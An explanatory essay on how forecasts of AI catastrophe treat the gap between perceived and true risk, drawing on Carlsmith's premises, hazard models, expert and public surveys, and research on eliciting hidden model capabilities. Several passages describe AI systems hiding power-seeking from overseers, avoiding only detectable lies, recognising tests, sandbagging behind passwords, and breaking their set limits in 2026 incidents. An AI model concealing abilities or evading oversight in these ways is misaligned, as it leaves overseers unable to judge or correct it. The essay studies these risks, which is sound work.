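# Perceived and Actual AI Danger: How Forecasts Model Caution That Depends on What Decision-Makers See

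## Perceived risk and true risk in forecasts of AI catastrophe

A quantitative forecast of AI catastrophe estimates the chance that, by a stated date, artificial intelligence will cause an irreversible disaster, such as human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over AI systems. Some forecasters break the path to disaster into steps and put a probability on each one. Others model how the danger changes month by month as AI systems improve and people react to them.

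Anyone forecasting AI catastrophe has to guess how people will behave as the danger grows. Companies may test their systems more carefully, governments may regulate, and a bad enough scare may halt development for a while. But people react to the danger they perceive. If an AI system is far more dangerous than anyone in government believes, the government will be only about as careful as its beliefs warrant.

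True risk is the chance of catastrophe that AI systems actually pose at a given time, whether or not anyone knows it. Perceived risk is the level of risk that a particular decision-maker believes exists and acts on. The perception gap is perceived risk minus true risk, so it is negative when a decision-maker underrates the danger and positive when they overrate it.

### How forecasters put numbers on catastrophe

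Joe Carlsmith, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, produced a much-discussed forecast of the step-by-step kind. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, estimated the chance that AI systems seeking power in ways nobody intended would permanently disempower humanity by 2070. He used six premises and gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones hold:

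- It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that make plans, understand how power works and beat the best humans at tasks such as science or hacking: 65 percent.
- People have strong incentives to build them: 80 percent.
- Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways prove much harder to build than systems that would, but that look attractive to deploy anyway: 40 percent.
- Some deployed systems do seek power in this way and cause more than $1 trillion of damage in total: 65 percent.
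- The power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power: 40 percent.
- That outcome amounts to an existential catastrophe: 95 percent.

The product of these is about 5 percent. In a May 2022 note, he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent. He also asked readers to treat the numbers as tentative, and his low and high estimates for the premises gave results from about 1 to about 40 percent.

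These estimates already include human reactions. Carlsmith gives the premise of trillion-dollar damage only 65 percent, partly because he expects people to have seen plenty of warning signs by then, so damage on that scale would require them to have responded badly. In another premise, he allows that the world might still respond effectively after such damage. Setting both premises to 100 percent would raise the total from about 5 percent to about 20. Some of that difference reflects human reactions, and some reflects other factors, such as the possibility that the systems are too limited to do so much harm. The forecast has no separate number for whether people notice the danger in time.

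A model that runs through time works with a different quantity, the hazard: the chance per month that the catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, takes the idea from economists' models of environmental disaster and applies it to a company building the most capable AI systems. Hazards add up over time. Call their sum the cumulative hazard, H. The probability of catastrophe over the whole period is then

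P = 1 − exp(−H)

where exp(−H) is the chance of getting through the period unharmed. A hazard of 0.01 a month for a year gives H = 0.12 and P of about 11 percent. The answer falls a little short of 12 percent because the catastrophe can happen only once, and a later month's hazard counts only if the earlier months passed safely.

The formula can also convert a probability into a hazard. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives a worked example in which the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent if companies go at full speed from AI that automates software engineering to AI that dominates top human experts, a period it puts at 18 months. Gan converts this probability into a cumulative hazard of about 1.386, or an average of nearly 0.08 a month. If caution halved the hazard in every month, the probability would fall by only a third, from 75 to 50 percent, so moderate caution leaves much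 of the danger in place when it is very high.

A model that includes caution needs a response function, a rule that turns perceived risk into caution. The rule can be proportional. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) describes the now dominant style of AI regulation this way, with regulators estimating how likely and how severe a harm is and applying controls to match. The rule can instead have a threshold. The AI Futures Project has proposed capping the danger that each leading company may create, for example at 1 percent a month. In Gan's version, a company goes at its own pace until its hazard reaches the cap, then slows down just enough to stay there and moves the freed computing power into safety research.

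Enforcing the cap requires an estimate of the hazard, which Gan leaves to outside assessors. Suppose the true hazard is 2 percent a month and the assessors believe it is 0.5 percent. The perception gap is minus 1.5 percentage points, so the cap never takes effect. The assessors would calculate a 6 percent chance of catastrophe over the year, but the true chance would be 21 percent.

### The argument that danger limits itself

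There is a hopeful argument that risk from AI should hold itself down. It has three premises:

1. Caution lowers risk.
2. Caution rises with perceived risk.
3. Perceived risk follows true risk soon enough for the caution to matter.

If all three hold, any rise in danger provokes a response that brings it back down, much as a thermostat holds a room near a set temperature. The researcher Ben Garfinkel made a version of this argument in 2020, which Carlsmith quotes. He argued that if AI progress is gradual and the problem is real, "people should notice that this is an issue" well before it becomes catastrophic. He hoped they would then stop building systems that keep failing in the same alarming way.

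The argument has some historical support. Carlsmith expects serious incidents to set off what he calls corrective feedback loops, in which companies recall products, governments pass laws and sign agreements, and a frightening enough failure leads to bans that would once have seemed out of the question. He notes that nuclear accidents helped shrink the nuclear power industry in countries like the United States, and that nuclear weapons have spread less than he would have predicted in 1950.

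Each premise is open to doubt, though, including the claim that caution lowers risk. Gan separates the danger of having a model in use, which builds up every month, from the danger of moving to a stronger model, which depends on how far ability advances. Spreading the same advance over more months, by itself, adds exposure to the models already in use and doesn't change the danger of the advance. Delay helps if people use the extra time for safety research.

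Climate change is evidence against the claim that caution rises with perceived risk, and Carlsmith calls the analogy sobering. A scientific consensus began to form in the 1980s, yet the problem has kept growing. Perception is part of the trouble, since some of those involved deny or play down the evidence. But many governments have understood the danger for decades without doing enough about it, and better measurement would not have fixed that.

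This section concerns the third premise, a factual claim about speed and accuracy that a forecaster can adopt without noticing. A forecaster who models caution as depending directly on true risk sets the perception gap to zero in every month of the forecast.

Perceived risk can also exceed true risk. *Dark Speculation* (2025), a paper on risk analysis for advanced AI, raises the case of a regulator or insurer who greatly overestimates the probability or severity of a catastrophe and might therefore delay or prohibit a technology. Carlsmith's nuclear power example may be such a case, since he thinks the retreat from nuclear energy plausibly did more harm than good. An overestimate leads to extra caution for a time, but it may also use up trust that people will need when a real danger arrives, so it is hard to treat overestimation as simply the safe mistake.

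### Correction, and the ability to see risk

Carlsmith uses "correction" to mean successful human intervention, in which people first notice that an AI system is gaining power in unintended ways and then stop it. Correction is easy in some cases, such as when a laboratory finds that a system has tried to open a Bitcoin wallet and shuts it down. It is much harder when a system has copied itself onto an unknown number of computers.

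He expects early, weaker systems to misbehave in ways that people catch, and calls these episodes warning shots. He thinks they should worry people a great deal, and that it is better if they come early, when they are easier to contain and there is more time to find a remedy. But he thinks relying on them is too optimistic, even if AI progress is gradual.

One of his reasons is that recognising a problem is different from solving it. If developers penalise a system for lying, it may learn to avoid only the lies they would detect. Another is that some developers will press ahead even when others are alarmed, either because they estimate the risk as lower or because they will accept more of it for profit or power. Only the lower estimate is a matter of perception, since a developer who knowingly accepts the danger already perceives it accurately.

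The reason most relevant to the third premise is that warning shots may become rarer as systems become more capable, whether or not anyone has made them safer. A more capable system can better predict which bids for power people would detect, and so avoid the ones that would fail. People could then see fewer incidents and conclude that earlier fixes had worked, or that the earlier trouble came from a lack of intelligence that better systems have outgrown. Perceived risk would fall while true risk rose. Carlsmith adds that the period of open misbehaviour might be very short, or might never come, because recognising that power is useful takes similar understanding to recognising the consequences of getting caught.

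This was a conditional argument about future systems, and it applies only to those with unintended aims. Where it applies, it undermines the idea that danger limits itself, because the visible signs of danger weaken as the danger grows. Garfinkel's argument relies on gradual progress, which gives people more time to look for these signs but doesn't guarantee that they will find many.

The 2022 report addresses the problem of noticing danger in its discussions of warning shots, deception and testing. *Paths and waystations in AI safety* (Carlsmith, 2025) treats it separately as risk evaluation, one of three "security factors". Risk evaluation is the ability to track and forecast how dangerous a given development is. The other two factors are safety progress, the ability to develop more capable AI safely, and capability restraint, the ability to hold back or steer development when safety requires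 it. In Carlsmith's simplified model, each developer has a capability frontier (the most powerful systems it has built so far) and a safety range (the most powerful systems it could build safely), and the aim is to keep the frontier inside the range.

He compares the situation to exploring a dark cave where patches of slime release poison gas when touched. A heat lamp can melt the slime safely, but the slime is hard to see and the explorers have only a weak flashlight. The heat lamp stands for safety progress, the flashlight for risk evaluation, and waiting until the way is clear for restraint. Explorers with a powerful heat lamp and plenty of patience can still die if they fail to see the slime. In the model, a developer can misjudge risk in two separate ways: it can be wrong about how capable its systems are, or about how capable a system it knows how to make safe.

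Better evidence might still arrive in time. Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, a later essay in the same series, treats political will as the main bottleneck to serious restraint, but says it could change a good deal as direct evidence of danger accumulates and AI touches more people's lives. Restraint also depends heavily on what governments believe about the risk. In one of the essay's examples, a country that builds superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) before its rival runs a 50 percent chance of causing extinction, and the chance drops to 10 percent if neither country rushes. A government that believes these figures may have good reason to go slowly as long as its rival does, but one that thinks the danger is imaginary will rush regardless and see no point in an agreement.

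### From ability to action

Information about a dangerous AI system can be lost at every step before people respond to it. Tests may miss some of what the system can do, the developer may not disclose everything the tests show, and other people may not understand the disclosures, pay attention to them, or act on them.

- Between ability and test results: AI models have increasingly come to distinguish tests from real use, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, so a dangerous ability could go undetected before release.
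- Between test results and disclosure: a company could find something alarming in a system that only its own staff use, and tell nobody outside for months.
- Between disclosure and understanding: leading systems answer expert-level science questions yet struggle to count the objects in an image, as Bengio and colleagues note, and someone who has watched one miscount may disbelieve an accurate account of what it can do in a laboratory.
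- Between understanding and attention: scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, but by Carlsmith's account the issue began to receive attention at the highest levels of government only in the late 1960s.
- Between attention and action: policymakers who take a risk seriously may still wait for conclusive data, which Bengio and colleagues warn can leave society exposed in the meantime.

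Even modest losses compound over a chain this long. If each of the five links passed on 80 percent of the signal, about a third of it would reach the end. The 80 percent is an invented figure, and some real links exaggerate the danger instead, as a sensational newspaper story can when it makes a weak system look formidable. Improving one link may achieve little, because even excellent tests don't help a government that never sees the results.

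The earlier links in the chain shape perceived risk, whereas the last link, from attention to action, belongs to the response function. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026), which deliberately gives no probability of extinction, describes a "capability-control gap" between what AI systems can do and society's means of understanding and restraining them. Failures anywhere along the chain can widen that gap. The perception gap is a narrower concept, because a society could know exactly how dangerous its AI systems were and still lack the means to control them.

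Some decision-makers also learn about a system's risks later than others, or not at all. The engineers who run a test know the result the same day, a regulator may have to wait for the company to publish it, and a legislator may hear of it only if the press reports it. A developer can therefore have a small perception gap about a system while the government that is supposed to restrain that developer has a large one.

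## Whose perception counts, and what it can be compared with

Several groups respond to AI, and they learn different things and have different powers. The simplest way to model caution ignores these differences and treats society as one decision-maker with one level of perceived risk.

| Observer | What usually reaches them | What they control |
|---|---|---|
| Company leaders | Internal test results and incidents, before outsiders hear of them | Training, release and safety spending |
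| Regulators | Whatever companies must report, plus any tests of their own | Inspections, penalties and orders, where the law allows them |
| Legislators | Briefings, hearings and the press | Laws, budgets and investigations |
| Security officials | Intelligence, contractors' claims and classified work | Military and intelligence uses of AI |
| The public | Products and the news | Votes, purchases and protest |

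Averaging these groups' beliefs can produce a badly wrong forecast. Suppose a regulator will step in once it believes the hazard has reached 2 percent a month. A company's leaders put the hazard at 6 percent, while the regulator and the public each put it at 0.5 percent. The average is about 2.3 percent, so a model that treats society as one decision-maker predicts regulation, but the regulator's own estimate is too low for it to act. The company could slow down voluntarily instead, but a less cautious rival may then overtake it.

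In the summer of 2026, several groups with different powers over AI development reacted to the same news. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes incidents that came to light in July and August, in which advanced AI models broke through the limits set for them and acted against real computer systems. Members of a House subcommittee asked OpenAI for a briefing, and a group of state attorneys general told the company to preserve its records. More than 1,000 researchers and engineers at AI companies signed a letter warning that AI development might outrun people's ability to understand or control it. They had no power to demand records, but unlike the officials, they had a part in building the next model.

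### What national security practitioners believe

The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, ran the survey behind that account. It invited 350 people, and 111 completed the questions between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Of those 111, 87 percent had served in the US government, and the median respondent had ten years of government experience.

The respondents' median estimate of the chance that AI will operate outside human control within ten years was 33 percent. But the middle half of the answers ran from 15 to 75 percent, with clusters near both ends, so the median describes few of them well. Only 26 percent of respondents saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing over 10 million people before 2050, and a majority put the chance of extinction within 50 years below 1 percent. Many evidently think AI could escape control without killing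 millions, so a modeller who used the 33 percent as their perceived risk of catastrophe would greatly overstate it.

The survey also asked how much catastrophic risk society should accept in exchange for the benefits of leading in AI. Only 56 people gave definite answers to both this question and the one about the probability of catastrophe. Of those, 45 percent put the risk in a higher band than they would accept, 16 percent put it in the same band, and 39 percent put it in a lower one. The headline figure of 61 percent "at or above" the acceptable level combines the first two groups, but some people in the second group may think the risk is slightly below their limit.

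Thirty-nine percent of respondents were confident that reliable warning signs would come before AI with human-level ability in all domains, and the same share were sceptical. In written answers, one respondent wrote, "We are fighting the war of 2023 still," and many said that their own community underestimates the pace of AI and cannot test systems without relying on the companies that sell them.

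These people are not a random sample of officials. The institute recruited them through professional networks, which probably favoured people who already take AI risk seriously, and it had support from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on that risk. They also finished answering before 21 July, when OpenAI published its account of the first of the summer's incidents. Their views may also differ from the government's. In its AI strategy of January 2026, the Pentagon holds that moving too slowly is riskier than using imperfectly aligned systems. A model of military caution should probably give more weight to the few people who write such strategies than to the median practitioner.

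### The public, the experts and acceptable risk

*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) compared the views of 1,100 members of the German public with those of 119 academic AI experts. *AI & Society* published the study as *Charting the AI perception gap* (2026). The "gap" in both titles is the difference between the two groups' views, either or both of which could be far from the truth.

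Each participant rated 15 of 71 short statements about what AI might do within ten years. The researchers converted the ratings to a scale from −100 to +100, so the scores are not probabilities. The average score for perceived risk was 35 among the public and 19 among the experts. For the likelihood that AI "destroys humanity", the public's score was −20 and the experts' was −76. But the experts gave higher risk scores than the public did to AI that knows everything about a person and to AI that can recreate itself.

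In their overall judgments of AI, experts also gave perceived benefits about three times as much weight as perceived risks, while the public gave benefits about twice as much. So even if both groups perceived the same risk, they might want different amounts of caution, and a model that separates them needs a response function for each.

These results have some large caveats. The differences between the groups were statistically clear but generally small. Most of the experts worked in Germany, and 11 of the 119 claimed only basic knowledge of AI. One-line scenarios also tend to bring out quick emotional reactions.

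Another group of researchers sounded more worried. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, reports on a survey that the research group AI Impacts conducted in December 2024 among people who publish at leading AI venues. The 1,580 respondents, about a tenth of those invited, gave a median chance of 10 percent that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power. Researchers at the leading companies were probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at these venues. The survey may therefore have missed many of the people who see internal test results first.

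Small changes in wording can also change the answers a lot. The same researchers gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2042. When the question was about automating every occupation, the answer was 2098.

Perceived ability and perceived risk don't always rise together. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares AI experts, the public and superforecasters, who are people with excellent records in forecasting competitions. Participants predicted when AI would succeed 80 percent of the time at software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. But only 42 percent of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years, compared with 58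 percent of the experts. A model that inferred each group's worry from the AI ability that group expects would wrongly predict that the public is the least worried of the three.

An Australian survey of 933 people measured how much danger from AI they would tolerate. Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, reports that 94 percent wanted AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. He compares that standard with expert forecasts of a 2 to 12 percent chance of catastrophe by 2100 and concludes that AI is at least 4,000 times too risky. Because this figure compares what the public wants with what forecasters believe, it doesn't show whether Australians underrate the danger.

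The survey is more useful as evidence about the response function. About 80 percent of respondents would support a ten-year delay in advanced AI if it cut the chance of catastrophe from 5 percent to 0.5 percent. Half would refuse even a 1 percent chance of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer. Noetel, one of the researchers, was arguing for regulation, and people may be more patient in a survey than when a delay means giving something up. Still, public opinion alone doesn't set policy. Australia's Productivity Commission, which advises the government, wanted AI-specific regulation only as a "last resort", while 74 percent of respondents worried more about too little regulation than too much.

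### The objection that nobody knows the true risk

All these surveys compare beliefs with other beliefs or with preferences. Measuring the perception gap itself would require knowing the true risk. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that nobody has a reliable way to estimate it.

A forecaster might justify a probability to a sceptic in three ways. The first is to count similar cases, as car insurers do, but no past event closely resembles extinction caused by AI. The second is to calculate from a theory. Astronomers can estimate the danger from large asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics, but no comparable theory covers technological progress and government. The third is personal judgment, which varies widely. In a 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of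 extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster at 0.38 percent.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's ordinary track record is almost no evidence of skill with very rare events, which makes it a poor guide to whose perception of such dangers to trust. They imagine one forecaster who always reports the true probability, and another who does the same but never goes below 1 percent. The second would overstate a one-in-a-million danger 10,000-fold, yet under a common scoring rule it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be confident that the first would score better.

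They suspect that published estimates are too high, partly because people who think AI could transform the world are more likely to study it. They leave out reasons the estimates might be too low because they think the burden of proof lies with people who want restrictive policies. That may be a fair rule for a policy debate, but it can't establish whether the perception gap is positive or negative.

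A reader's comment under the essay notes that the chance of an asteroid wiping out humanity depends on whether anyone would deflect it. An estimate of AI's true hazard likewise depends on the level of caution it assumes, so anyone who gives one should state that level. Even a baseline with no safety work is hard to define for AI, because making a system do what its users want is part of making a good product.

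Given this objection, a forecaster can't report the perception gap for catastrophe as a measured quantity. But leaving the gap out of a model amounts to assuming it is zero, which the objection doesn't justify. The forecaster can instead try several sizes of gap and see how much the forecast changes.

### Partial yardsticks

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people can usefully forecast AI milestones, such as test scores and economic effects. The outcomes are known often enough to show whose forecasts were wrong, so we can at least partly measure the gap between perceived and actual ability.

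One method is to retest the same system later. If better tools reveal in September that a model could already write working cyberattacks in March, people who thought in March that it couldn't had underrated it. The later test gives only a minimum for what the model could do, since a better test might reveal more. Another method is to wait for disclosures. The incidents of summer 2026 gave outsiders facts about AI behaviour that they had lacked when the institute's survey closed. This method can show what people didn't know and for how long, but it misses anything that is never disclosed.

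Forecasts with known outcomes provide the most systematic evidence. In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how well the best AI systems would do on a set of very hard programming problems. The median expert predicted a score of 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* says that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. But a reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five, two more than the top earlier models had solved between them. The experts' forecasts were too low, but saying that GPT-5.2 reached the predicted score four years early makes the surprise sound bigger than it was.

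The 2022 tournament, which had 169 participants, offers a longer record. Experts and superforecasters did about equally well overall on the 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Both groups underestimated AI progress. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports their forecasts for three tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. Experts had given probabilities of 21, 25 and 44 percent to the results that AI systems went on to achieve, and superforecasters had given 9, 7 and 20 percent.

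The superforecasters were thus slower to anticipate AI progress, and they also gave much lower odds of extinction. Their errors about progress are some evidence that their extinction estimates are also too low, but they don't prove it. People can misjudge how fast AI will learn mathematics and still be right that humans will keep control of it.

People have both underestimated and overestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. The scenario *AI 2027*, in which AI reaches superintelligence during 2027, overestimated progress by more. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measured progress had reached about 65 percent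 of the predicted pace, which they later revised to about 75 percent.

Whether a perception is too high or too low also depends on what it is compared with. A forecaster at the blog Planned Obsolescence overestimated AI's benchmark scores for 2025 and badly underestimated its revenue. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks and the forecasts built on them greatly exaggerate the length of the tasks AI can handle in real research. The same official could therefore underestimate next year's benchmark scores and overestimate what AI can do in a laboratory.

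Even a perfect measure of perceived ability would leave much of the risk of catastrophe uncertain. The first of the six premises in Carlsmith's forecast is that AI with certain abilities will be possible and affordable, which he gives a probability of 65 percent. If everyone learned for certain that this premise was true, raising it to 100 percent with the others unchanged, his total would rise from about 5 percent to about 8. People would still have to judge whether safe systems are much harder to build and whether people would contain a dangerous one.

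The absence of a catastrophe is also weak evidence about the actual danger. The chance of getting through a year without one is about 89 percent if the hazard is 1 percent a month, and about 99 percent if it is 0.1 percent. Someone who began the year thinking these two hazards equally likely should still give the higher one a 47 percent chance after a year without a catastrophe. A tenfold error in perceived risk could therefore last for many such years.

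### Private belief and common knowledge

Surveys record what people believe privately. To act together, people often also need common knowledge, meaning everyone knows something, everyone knows that the others know it, and so on.

This distinction is central to Eliezer Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). He drew on a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students responded 75 percent of the time when alone, but only 10 percent of the time when sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke. Yudkowsky argued that a fire alarm helps even people who have already noticed smoke, because it makes leaving socially acceptable. He expected no equivalent for artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities), and thought experts might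 keep disagreeing about how near it was until very late.

Katja Grace replied in *Beyond fire alarms* (2021) that the fire alarm is a poor model for public responses to AI. She argued that large dangers rarely come with one, and that people act on some of them anyway as evidence accumulates and they talk to one another. If she is right, the lack of one decisive event is less worrying, because smaller signals can prompt some of the response.

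The evidence from 2026 partly supports each side. Officials can learn from a published survey that many colleagues share a worry they had kept to themselves, and engineers can learn the same from an open letter. But the practitioners whom Tkeshelashvili and colleagues surveyed also said that the government has no framework for turning a warning sign into a decision, which means that people can all see the sign and still not know who should act on it.

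The distinction affects both when a forecaster should expect a response and how quickly it will happen. Suppose 60 out of 100 officials privately favour a pause, but each believes that only 20 do and will speak up only if they think at least half agree. Nobody speaks up, so a model based on their private beliefs wrongly predicts a pause. If someone then publishes the true count, all 60 may speak up within a week, although nobody's estimate of the danger has changed.

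## Abilities that testing fails to bring out

Most outsiders learn what an AI system can do from test results. Each test uses a particular set-up, with its own wording, tools, limit on computing time and number of attempts, and the same system may do far better in a different one. Outsiders' perceived risk can therefore be wrong even if companies keep no secrets and officials read every report correctly.

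### Ability, performance and inclination

Demonstrated performance is what a system did in a particular test. Ability is what it can do in some reasonable setup, even one nobody has tried. Inclination is what it tends to do when it has a choice. A chatbot's refusal to write a computer virus is evidence about its inclination, and a tester who records the refusal as a failure may wrongly conclude that the chatbot can't write one.

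Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, define a model as having an ability if some reasonable prompt, the text a user gives it, gets it to perform well. A prompt isn't reasonable if it supplies the ability. For example, a fair test of a model's French could ask it to imitate a professional translator, but couldn't include a French dictionary in the prompt. The definition leaves out whatever further training could add, which matters a good deal when anyone can download a model and retrain it.

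Success in a test is therefore stronger evidence of what a system can do than failure is of what it can't. If a system does a task repeatedly, it can do that task, unless the questions were faulty or the answers leaked into its training data. Failure shows only that this set-up didn't work. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) argue in *Frontier Lag* that a claim about a model's ability is really a claim about the test conditions if it leaves them out.

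A model's failure on a test should be more reassuring if the test is good at bringing out the ability. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a model can carry out some dangerous task. A failure should lower that estimate to about 9 percent if the test brings out the ability nine times in ten when the model has it, but only to about 33 percent if the test brings it out half the time.

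Elicitation means getting a system to show the most it can do. The elicitation gap is the difference between what a system does in a test and what the same system does with better elicitation.

### What a better set-up can add

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) surveyed ways of improving a model after its initial training. To compare gains on very different tests, they converted each gain into training compute, the amount of computation used to train a model. For an enhanced model trained with compute C, they estimated the compute C′ that a model without the enhancement would need to reach the same score. The ratio C′/C is the compute-equivalent gain.

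For example, researchers trained a fairly small model called Toolformer to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. It beat GPT-3 on factual and mathematical questions, even though GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training compute. On those questions, the tools therefore helped more than a 20-fold increase in training compute would have.

| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of original training | Cost of each use |
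|---|---|---|---|
| Tools (Toolformer) | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Solved examples in the prompt | Over 26 on one language benchmark, less on others | None | 5 to 50 times higher |
| Software that runs the model as an agent | Over 10 on a coding benchmark | None | About 80 times higher |
| Generating 100 answers and picking the best-rated | Over 26 on a mathematics benchmark | About 0.05% | 200 times higher |
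| Further training on a larger model's explanations | About 10 on a range of benchmarks | About 2.5% | Unchanged |

Most of the enhancements in the survey improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would. Some needed further training, which typically cost less than 1 percent as much as the original training, and sometimes less than 0.01 percent. For GPT-4, whose training compute cost about $50 million according to the survey, that would be less than $500,000 and $5,000 respectively. Many people besides the original developer can afford this further training, and they can do it after the official tests are over.

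The numbers are rough. Davidson and his co-authors took them from other researchers' papers, ran no experiments of their own and had little confidence in any single estimate. They also left open how much the enhancements would achieve in combination, or on much larger models. Many enhancements help with only one kind of task, whereas more training compute tends to help with nearly everything.

### Scaffolding

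A scaffold is software around a model that organises its work, for example by splitting a task into steps, running tools and passing the results back. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) cites a finding by Pimpale and colleagues that Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33 percent of a set of software problems with little effort to bring out its abilities and 62.2 percent with more.

The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, compares models in a minimal scaffold with models in the best scaffold that outside developers had built. The difference was largest in late 2024, when the better scaffolds raised average success on software problems by almost 40 percent. Historically, the newest model in a minimal scaffold had failed to match the best agent built on the previous generation. An official who saw only the minimal results would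 therefore have underestimated what models could do by at least one generation.

The institute's more recent tests suggest that the two are converging. The institute couldn't tell whether scaffolds had begun to matter less, whether scores on the benchmark had no room left to rise, or whether developers hadn't yet built good scaffolds for the latest models.

Starace, an independent researcher, tested whether scaffolds matter less for stronger models. He ran five models in three scaffolds, with three attempts at each of 139 questions from GAIA, a benchmark of general office-style tasks such as searching the web and reading files. The model alternated between planning and acting in one scaffold, wrote a complete plan first in another, and played separate planner, worker and reviewer roles in the third.

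He had predicted before collecting the data that the most capable models would depend least on their scaffolds, but the results contradicted this prediction. On the harder questions, the scaffold changed the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.7, the most capable Anthropic model in the study, by 28 percentage points and that of GPT-5.5 by only 6.

The 28-point difference excludes runs that a software defect disrupted, and it falls to 14 points if those runs are counted as failures. The simplest scaffold also had different tools, which may explain some of its poor results. Still, the study gives little reason to expect the elicitation gap to close by itself as models improve.

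Scaffolds may affect what a system can do more than how it tends to behave. Starace cites another large study, of six leading models, in which scaffolds had little effect on measured safety when the question format stayed the same. If that holds up, testers could have a fairly stable picture of a system's tendencies but a poor one of its abilities.

### More computing time and repeated attempts

Models can also do better with more time to work. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured this at the UK AI Security Institute in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They gave six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 much larger budgets of tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, and let them submit answers repeatedly. They told the model whether each answer was correct in only half of the runs.

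| Benchmark | Usual token budget | Expanded budget | Gain from the larger budget | Gain from repeated submissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points | 6.4 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points | 17.3 points |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points | 10.4 points |
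| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points | 14.4 points |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points | 14.2 points |

The two kinds of gain overlap, so they can't be added together. The gains from larger budgets on the first two benchmarks are averages, and they varied widely between models. The mathematics test used only 12 problems.

A larger budget doesn't always help. Scores on the medical benchmark barely changed when the budget grew more than 600-fold, and scores on the software benchmarks rose little because their usual budgets were already large. So a low score at a small budget could mean either a real limit or too little time, and the tester has to try a larger budget to find out which.

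The researchers also drew on earlier data from 71 cybersecurity exercises. All ten models tested were still improving at 50 million tokens, where the test stopped. Even with this very large token budget, the tests did not show the models' limits in cybersecurity, one of the fields that worries governments most.

Newer models generally made better use of the extra budget. On the mathematics problems, the two oldest models stopped improving early, while later ones generally kept improving. A test with a fixed budget may therefore understate the abilities of each new generation by more than it did the last.

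### Abilities that a system conceals

The cases so far assume that the system performs as well as it can in a poor test set-up. A system could also perform worse than it is able to, which researchers call sandbagging. Naturally occurring cases are hard to study because a tester who can't bring out an ability doesn't know it is there.

Greenblatt and his co-authors created artificial cases of hidden abilities by training models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They then tried to recover the abilities without the password, on tasks such as writing code, solving mathematics problems and answering multiple-choice questions.

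On tasks with long answers, further training on a single good example often recovered most of the lost performance, though multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. Training on one subject often restored performance in others, even when each subject had its own password.

The method worked less well when the examples were poor. If the researchers had no examples but could recognise a correct answer, they could reward the model for producing one. This often worked too, but it failed when the model started out so weak that it almost never answered correctly.

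That limitation matters most when an AI system surpasses human experts at a task, because nobody can write examples good enough to bring out its full ability. Testers might still be able to reward success, but only on tasks where they can check the answer.

These were also fairly easy cases, because the researchers had hidden the abilities behind a simple rule. A real system might hide them in a more complicated way. The experiment doesn't show how often real systems hide abilities, but it shows that further training can recover hidden ones. Testers who only try different prompts are not using one of their strongest methods.

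In the UK AI Security Institute's tests of models released up to October 2025, models could sometimes deliberately underperform when told to, but the institute had found no evidence that they attempted this spontaneously.

By July 2026 a large international group of researchers sounded more worried. In the *Singapore Consensus*, an agreed list of research priorities, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) describe abilities and behaviours that undermine human control as a major challenge to safety testing in practice. They call for tests that still work when a system can tell it is being tested (evaluation awareness) and may understate its abilities or conceal its aims. But they don't say how often this happens, so a modeller can't take a rate from their work.

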